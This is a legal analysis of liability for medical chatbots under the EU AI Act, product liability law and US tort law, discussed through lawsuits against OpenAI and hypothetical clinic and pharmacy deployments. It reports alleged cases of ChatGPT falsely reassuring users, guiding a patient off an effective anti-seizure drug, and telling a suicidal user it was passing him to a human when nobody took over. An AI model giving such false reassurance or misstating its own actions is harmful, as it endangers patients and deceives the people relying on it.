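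Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* notes that the first provider then has to cooperate closely with the new one and supply the necessary information. But Article 25 exempts a first provider that clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A label such as "not for clinical use" can therefore free a university from handing over its documentation, even when a clinic has taken on all of the provider's duties and needs it to fulfil them.

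These duties don't apply yet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers moved them to fixed dates, which the National Law Review gives as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and the later date to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain.

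The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the model's provider and the system's provider can be different companies. Someone who modifies a model takes over its provider's duties only if the modification passes a threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A clinic that writes a system prompt uses no computing power for training, so it won't become the model's provider, but it can still become the chatbot's provider.

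Device law already has a similar rule in force. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Some changes don't count, such as translating the instructions under certain conditions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces a recital that preserves this exception under the AI Act. If the original chatbot was not a device, a clinic that gives it a medical purpose and offers it under its own name would most likely be the manufacturer from the start. In the United States, under FDA's rule on intended uses, a distributor or seller who intends a product for different uses than its maker did must supply labelling for the new uses.

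### A university's chatbot on a clinic's website

Suppose a university in the EU adapts MedGemma to study how patients describe their symptoms. It puts the chatbot on a public web page, labelled "Research prototype. Not for clinical use." A local clinic wants to add the chatbot to its own website, under the heading "Ask us about your symptoms". If the university and the clinic both behave well, they do the following.

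| Step | University | Clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Passes on Google's restrictions, admits only study volunteers, stops other websites from embedding the page | Nothing yet |
| Clinic asks to use it | Refuses, or agrees in writing to one purpose and one fixed version | States its purpose, reads the licence and the model card |
| Before launch | Shares test results and known failures, even if the law doesn't require it | Gets any certification it needs, tests with lay users, puts a clinician in charge |
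| In use | Gives notice before any change to the model or system prompt | Keeps its phone line staffed, reviews conversations that mention warning signs |
| Dangerous answer | Saves the records, withdraws that version everywhere | Contacts the patient, switches the chatbot off, reports a serious incident to the regulator |
| Project ends | Announces a date and closes the page | Removes the chatbot and tells patients where to go instead |

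Suppose the clinic doesn't ask. Its web designer copies a line of code that displays the university's page inside the clinic's, and the frame cuts off the label at the top. On Sunday night, a patient with a sore calf and shortness of breath sees the clinic's logo and asks the chatbot whether the symptoms can wait until Monday.

The label might not have helped much even if it had been visible, because someone at home could take "not for clinical use" as an instruction to doctors. A label saying "For study volunteers only. Do not use this to decide whether you need a doctor" would be much harder to misread.

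By writing the heading, the clinic has given the chatbot a medical purpose. The clinic is probably now the manufacturer of an uncertified medical device, and from August 2028 it would probably also be the provider of a high-risk AI system. It may also be breaking Google's terms, which require authorisation from health regulators where the law requires it. Google can end the agreement if it reasonably thinks that a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer, and everyone bound by the terms would then have to delete the model.

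The university is in a better legal position, but that position weakens with time. The server's records usually show which websites visitors come from, and blocking visitors from the clinic's site would take a few minutes. If 300 people a week arrive from the clinic and the university does nothing, it can hardly claim that it never expected patients to use the chatbot.

Then a doctoral student who wants to study short conversations changes the system prompt so that the chatbot asks fewer questions. She sees this as an ordinary experiment, but it is an untested change to a service that patients are using, and nobody at the clinic knows about it. NEDA says much the same thing happened with Tessa.

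The clinic also has to find out where patients' messages go. Of the 170 medical chatbots in the GPT Store that could connect to outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that Ogundoyin and colleagues could open.

Certification takes longer and costs more than most small clinics can manage, so the university should usually say no. The clinic could instead use a chatbot for opening hours and appointments, and give people with symptoms a phone number.

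Before releasing a demonstration, its makers should be able to tick off each of these points:

- The licence of the underlying model allows the demonstration, and its restrictions appear in the new terms.
- The notice names the decisions that people must not base on the answers, and somebody outside the project has explained it back correctly.
- Urgent symptoms still produce an urgent referral when the system prompt is missing.
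- Somebody has tried to embed the page on another website and failed.
- A person with the condition in question has spent an hour trying to get harmful advice.
- One named person checks weekly where visitors come from and can close the page the same day.
- The page has a closing date.

An organisation that wants to adopt one needs a different list:

- It knows which model is inside and has read that model's licence, as well as the licence of the software around it.
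- It has written down what patients will use the chatbot for, and a lawyer has compared this with device law and the AI Act.
- The test results are for the same version, the same purpose and the same kind of user.
- The supplier has promised in writing to announce changes, and staff repeat a fixed set of urgent questions after each one.
- Patients know who receives their messages.
- When somebody reports a bad answer, staff search for similar ones in other conversations before they call it fixed.
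- The people whose work the chatbot takes over stay in place until it has run safely for several months, and the organisation could bring them back if it had to switch the chatbot off overnight.

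## Liability for injury and what a disclaimer does to it

If the patient with the sore calf believes the clinic's chatbot and stays at home, a regulator can have the page closed, but the patient will probably have to sue to get compensation. Most of these lawsuits rest on tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate a person they have injured. Contract law is relevant mainly because the company will cite terms the user accepted.

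### What the injured person has to prove

The main claims differ in what the user must show, and in how much a disclaimer or a liability clause can weaken them.

| Claim | What the user has to prove | What a disclaimer can do | What a liability clause can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The company owed the user care, was careless, and so caused the injury | Show that the company took some care, or that the user was partly at fault | Sometimes bar the claim in the US, never in Britain |
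| Defective design | The product's design was unsafe and caused the injury | Little, if a safer design was practicable | Nothing |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn adequately of a danger it knew or could have known, and a better warning would have prevented the injury | Defeat the claim, if it describes the danger clearly | Nothing in a product claim |
| Misrepresentation | The company made a false statement, at least carelessly, and the user reasonably relied on it | Make it unreasonable to rely on the statement | Nothing if the company lied |

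All four claims require proof of causation, and a disclaimer does not change what physically caused an injury. EconoTimes reports that the level of lamotrigine in Bowen Wan's blood after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. This is good evidence that she had cut her dose drastically, but not that the cut killed her.

Negligence also depends on which standard of care applies. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Wan's epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, said it would have been malpractice for him to take away a medicine that was clearly working. A court would normally ask what a reasonable software company would have done, which is a lower standard. The court would hold OpenAI to something like Poolos's standard only if it accepted that ChatGPT was practising medicine.

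A disclaimer is most useful against a claim for professional malpractice. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that such a claim needs some kind of agreement to give professional advice, and that OpenAI makes such an agreement harder to find by sending users to a licensed professional. He was talking about legal advice, but malpractice claims against doctors also usually depend on a doctor-patient relationship.

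Disclaimers can also defeat misrepresentation claims, particularly those about money. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a British bank carelessly gave a good reference for a customer that later failed. The company that had relied on the reference lost its case because the bank had given it "without responsibility". A general notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is much weaker against a specific false statement, because it would hardly put a user on guard against that statement. For example, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing the conversation to a human, but that nobody took over, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

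### American law on waivers and warnings

OpenAI's 2024 terms of use capped its total liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year, whichever was more. If that clause were enforceable, a user with a free account who spent a week in intensive care could recover at most $100.

A disclaimer probably isn't enforceable against a product claim for injury. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, disclaimers and waivers do not bar claims that a new product injured somebody. California's Supreme Court had reached much the same position in the 1960s, reasoning that a manufacturer should not be able to limit its own responsibility for defective products.

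A disclaimer's effect on negligence claims is less clear. California courts often uphold waivers of ordinary negligence, for example at gyms, but not of gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court also struck down a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign, partly because the hospital provided an essential service to people in no position to bargain. OpenAI could argue that nobody needs ChatGPT the way a patient needs a hospital, but it weakens that argument when it promotes ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" for people who live far from a hospital.

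Under the *Restatement*, a company must also design a danger out of its product if it reasonably can, and a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The usual example is a machine with an exposed blade, where a guard would prevent more injuries than a warning sticker. For a chatbot, the guard might be training it to send people with sudden breathlessness to hospital, and the sticker is the disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a user in California shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

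A warning matters more when the user claims that the company failed to warn. Scott Winters's lawyers call ChatGPT's footer "small" and "meager", and argue that OpenAI should have prominently disclosed the inaccuracy of its medical advice and the risk of following it. That criticism is fair, but Winters also has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did, and California courts have generally declined to presume this. The experiments on notices described earlier suggest that most warnings change little, which weakens his case. OpenAI could cite them to argue that no notice would have protected him, but this would undermine its claim that the notice made the product safe.

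### Britain and the European Union

British law is simpler. Under section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude or restrict its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies the same ban to dealings between businesses. A company can't avoid the ban by rewording the clause to say it owed no duty of care, as the House of Lords held in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a case about a surveyor's disclaimer.

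These rules only stop a company from avoiding liability it would otherwise have. The user must still prove negligence, and a clear notice can be evidence that the company was careful. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability for defective products, which means liability without proof of carelessness. The Act covers goods and electricity, but it is unsettled whether it covers software accessed over the internet.

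The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lists software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers online services as well as programs that people install. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A chatbot already on the market by then probably falls under the new directive once its maker changes it substantially, and replacing the underlying model may well count as such a change.

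Four parts of the Directive bear directly on disclaimers:

| Subject | Rule | Effect on a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractual exclusions (Article 15) | Neither a contract nor national law may exclude or limit liability to the injured person | A $100 cap is worthless against an injury claim |
| Warnings (a recital) | A warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe | A footer can't cure dangerous reassurance |
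| Foreseeable use (Article 7) | Courts judge safety partly by how people can reasonably be expected to use the product | "Not for diagnosis" doesn't remove diagnosis from the assessment |
| The user's own fault (Article 13) | National courts may reduce or refuse compensation | A user who ignored a clear warning may get less |

Under Article 7, the product's presentation also matters, so a company can still influence what people are entitled to expect by stating the product's purpose honestly. It would be hard for OpenAI to argue that medical use was unforeseeable, because it has counted the health messages it receives.

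The Directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. People can also claim compensation for medically recognised psychological injury, which would matter to someone who became mentally ill after following a chatbot's advice.

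A company's best defence under the Directive is that information is not a product. According to a recital, product liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar conclusion in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

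An AI developer could argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. Courts have not yet ruled on this defence, but they will probably reject the broad version of it. The software's purpose is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer looks more like a malfunction than a misprint does. The Directive would also have very little effect on chatbots if it covered the program but excluded its output.

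### When an answer counts as a product

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on bad information in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. A US federal appeals court applying California law held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court also found that no warning was needed, so the publisher won even though it had given no disclaimer.

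The precedent protects chatbot developers less than it protects publishers. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, and the court worried that making publishers check everything would discourage them from publishing. By contrast, a chatbot developer trains the model that writes the answer, and can test it. The court also distinguished books from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and a book to a guide on how to use one, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

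A chatbot's answer can resemble either the mushroom book or the chart. A general explanation of blood clots is close to the book, since it gives every reader the same ideas. A schedule for taking one woman from 400 milligrams of an anti-seizure drug to zero is closer to the chart, because she is meant to follow it step by step. This suggests that tailored advice, which also poses most of the danger, should carry more product liability than general information.

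The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on Character.AI, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway left the free-speech question open and allowed Garcia's product claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed claims against Google as an alleged component supplier, so a model's supplier can face a product claim over someone else's app, although the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

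Conway's distinction is hard to apply in medical cases. The chatbot's statement that Winters's groin was probably fine is an expression. The memory feature, the tendency to agree with users and the disappearance of referrals in long conversations are easier to call design defects. Lawyers have good reason to plead design defects, and Winters's lawyers did. But if these features injured him, they did so only through the sentences they helped to produce.

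California's judges may not follow Conway. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge handling the state's coordinated lawsuits over social media addiction, rejected the claims that the platforms were products but let a negligence claim continue. No appellate court appears to have decided the question for chatbots. George Mason University (2026) notes in slides that calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law that some regard as "highly punitive". If courts decide that chatbots are not products, injured users can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove carelessness, and a liability clause is more likely to defeat their claim.

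In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, without deciding whether its chatbot was a product. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page on the airline's website ruled this out. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the website over another.

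The tribunal's decision is not binding on other courts, but it strongly supports holding a company responsible for what its chatbot writes. Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal's reasoning applies only partly to medical advice, because Air Canada is the obvious authority on its own fares, so relying on its chatbot was clearly reasonable. OpenAI would argue that nobody should regard it as an authority on epilepsy, but the clinic in the earlier example could not make the same argument about its symptom page.

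### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Winters's complaint, published by Tech Justice Law, contains eight claims, some of them much weaker than others.

| Claim | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Defective design, under strict liability and as negligence | The strict version needs ChatGPT to be a product |
| Failure to warn, under strict liability and as negligence | He must show that a better warning would have changed what he did |
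| Negligence through unlicensed medical practice | One of the two laws it relies on took effect after his injury |
| Unfair competition | The law requires lost money or property, and he alleges mainly that he gave OpenAI valuable data |
| Negligent undertaking, against chief executive Sam Altman | He must prove that Altman personally took over safety work and rushed it |
| Invasion of privacy | It treats influence over his thinking as an intrusion, which is novel |

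If Winters's unlicensed-practice claim succeeded, the defendant would have to prove that it was not careless. California presumes carelessness when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that the law exists to prevent. But the complaint relies partly on AB 489, which became operative in January 2026, more than five months after his embolism. The older ban on practising medicine without a licence was already in force, so the claim can survive without AB 489.

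California exempts some unlicensed healers from that ban if they disclose that they have no licence, a rare case in which a disclaimer can make conduct lawful. The exemption doesn't cover healers who recommend stopping a prescribed drug, or whose diagnosis and treatment create a risk of serious harm. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI doesn't qualify, but their key sentence is garbled and, read literally, means that OpenAI did neither of these things. They also ask for "survival damages", a remedy for the estates of people who have died. A court would probably let them correct such errors.

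Winters wants compensation, plus punitive damages meant to punish OpenAI. He also asks the court to order the company to make its chatbot refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment in a way users can't get around, to give clearer warnings, to destroy GPT-4o, and to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Sam Nelson's parents also want the health products paused, according to Bloomberg Law.

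Punitive damages depend heavily on what OpenAI knew. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the Winters complaint points out that OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4o acknowledged the risk of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" before Winters was injured. Few users read such reports, so the passage did little to warn them, but it is useful evidence that the company knew of the risk. It would be bad if this led companies to publish less, but courts can avoid that by asking what a company did about a risk after disclosing it.

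Wan's parents also bring eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Colliander reports that they accuse OpenAI of practising medicine and psychology unlawfully. They seek compensation, punitive damages and changes to ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice, according to EconoTimes. In a separate case, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law, and it may well make the same argument about medicine.

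OpenAI has a partial defence in the Wan case because lamotrigine's official label calls for reducing the drug over at least two weeks, and the first schedule ChatGPT allegedly wrote took about 25 days. The pace alone was therefore not obviously reckless. The stronger criticism is that ChatGPT helped the patient stop an effective drug without involving her doctor, then allegedly praised her for declining a blood test that would have revealed the change.

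CBS News reported on 16 October 2026 that David Rosenthal is suing OpenAI, alleging that it broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. His case, like those of Winters and Wan's parents, is at an early stage, and no ruling has been reported on whether OpenAI is liable to any of them.

The Wan case has joined a group of California lawsuits over ChatGPT that one San Francisco judge is handling together, Colliander reports. Another lawsuit joined the group, known as JCCP 5431, on 3 February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same preliminary questions in every case. One early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect dozens of families, though each would still have to prove what caused its own loss.

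### Medical advice and song lyrics

Wan's parents argue that OpenAI protected copyright better than it protected patients. They say its rules strictly forbid its models from reproducing copyrighted text, while the rule against medical advice is only a default that a user can override in conversation. Winters makes a similar argument about ending conversations, which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had already made in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

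In a design claim, the comparison with song lyrics is evidence that a safer design existed. If OpenAI could block lyrics, it could have blocked a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug, and giving the lyrics more protection is difficult to defend. The comparison also suggests that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and decided that this risk did not deserve one.

The family's account of the rules is partly wrong, because the Model Spec did not let users override the medical rule. If Wan persuaded ChatGPT to set the rule aside, ChatGPT broke the rule, and ranking the rule higher would not necessarily have made ChatGPT follow it.

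OpenAI's public reply does not address the argument. Colliander reports that the company pointed out, as it did after Nelson's death, that the case involved an older version, and added that newer models are better at recognising acute situations. A better answer would be that software can compare a reply with known lyrics, but no such list exists for bad medical advice. A firm ban on all medical advice would also have blocked the stroke warning to Ayrin Santoso.

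That answer is a good argument against the broad refusals Winters wants, but a weak one against a narrow refusal. A request to reduce an anti-seizure drug to zero is easy to recognise, and few people would lose anything important if the chatbot sent them to a pharmacist or the prescribing doctor instead. The Wan family would have a stronger case if they asked for that limit and left general medical questions alone.

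### Told, agreed, chose

The developer's best argument is that responsibility passes to users because the company warned them of the risk, they agreed to the terms, and they chose what to do. OpenAI made all three points in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family, citing its warnings and terms of use and blaming Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that "the machine is not your mother, your mechanic", or their doctor.

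There is a serious argument for letting disclaimers limit liability. Adults are free to read medical books, refuse treatment and take foolish risks. If a company had to pay for all of their mistakes, it would stop answering medical questions, and people without a doctor would lose the most.

**Users were told.** ChatGPT shows every user a footer warning that it can make mistakes, but Wan also got a reply about her own case, which said she had no reason to worry. When a general warning conflicts with a specific reassurance, most people will sensibly give more weight to the reassurance. OpenAI is responsible for the contradiction because it wrote the footer and trained the model that wrote the reassurance. The premise that users were told is much stronger if the notice names the danger, as "Cannot tell you it is safe to wait" does, and the model's answers are consistent with the notice.

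Users accept a chatbot's terms, and a court will usually enforce them in a dispute about a subscription. But accepting a contract months earlier is poor evidence that a user accepted the risk of a particular answer about a particular symptom. Under British law, agreeing to or knowing about such a term does not by itself mean that a consumer voluntarily accepted the risk. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, told Bloomberg Government that if users accuse OpenAI of malpractice, it could countersue them for breaking its terms. He also doubted whether the terms would be a sufficient defence. A countersuit would not answer a claim that the product was defective.

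The strongest argument against liability is that users chose to rely on the chatbot, and it is stronger still when they had good advice from somebody else. Nobody forced Winters to ignore the members of his church, or Rosenthal to ignore his doctor. But the claim is that ChatGPT gave false reassurance, which would mean the users chose on bad information. A company also can't call reliance unexpected when it promotes stories of users who relied on its chatbot and did well. In California, a user's own carelessness normally reduces the compensation without cancelling it, which seems the right result for most of these cases.

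### Three parties who each ignored a limit

Suppose a pharmacy chain in California offers a symptom chatbot built on another company's model. The developer released the model even though its tests showed that the model stopped making urgent referrals in long conversations more often than the developer's own release limit allowed. The chain ignored the developer's rule requiring a licensed professional and wrote in the system prompt, "Keep customers calm and avoid sending them to hospital." A customer with a sore calf and new breathlessness saw a notice reading "Cannot tell you it is safe to wait. Trouble breathing: call 911." The chatbot told him he could wait, and he waited two days. He had a pulmonary embolism and survived with lasting heart damage.

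A jury might reasonably assign 45% of the fault to the chain, which deliberately suppressed referrals and could have avoided the injury by deleting one sentence. It might assign 35% to the developer, which knew about the defect, and 20% to the customer, who ignored a clear notice but had received a direct answer that contradicted it. Suppose his losses are $600,000 in medical costs and earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. His share of the fault would reduce the damages he can recover from $1,000,000 to $800,000.

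If the chain is bankrupt and uninsured, any other defendant in a California negligence case may have to pay all of the recoverable economic loss, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

| | Recoverable in total | What the developer pays if the chain can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical costs and earnings | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Pain and suffering | $320,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $620,000 |

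The customer loses $180,000 because the chain can't pay. If the court instead treats the chatbot as one defective product that both companies supplied, the developer probably has to pay the full $800,000, because California doesn't usually let companies that supplied the same defective product divide strict liability between them at the injured person's expense. In Britain and under the EU's new Directive, the developer could also have to pay the full award, after any reduction for the customer's fault.

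The percentages depend on the facts. If the screen had shown only a line about mistakes, the customer's share might fall to 5%. If his wife, a nurse, had told him to go to hospital, his share might rise to 35%. If the developer had trained the model to make the referral and tested it properly, but the chain's system prompt had suppressed the referral, the chain might bear nearly all of the companies' share.

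The developer's contract with the chain probably includes an indemnity, a promise to repay the developer for claims like this one. The indemnity can't reduce what the developer owes the customer, and it is worth little if the chain is bankrupt. A developer that relies on contracts to control its deployers should therefore check whether those deployers are insured, as well as whether they follow the rules.
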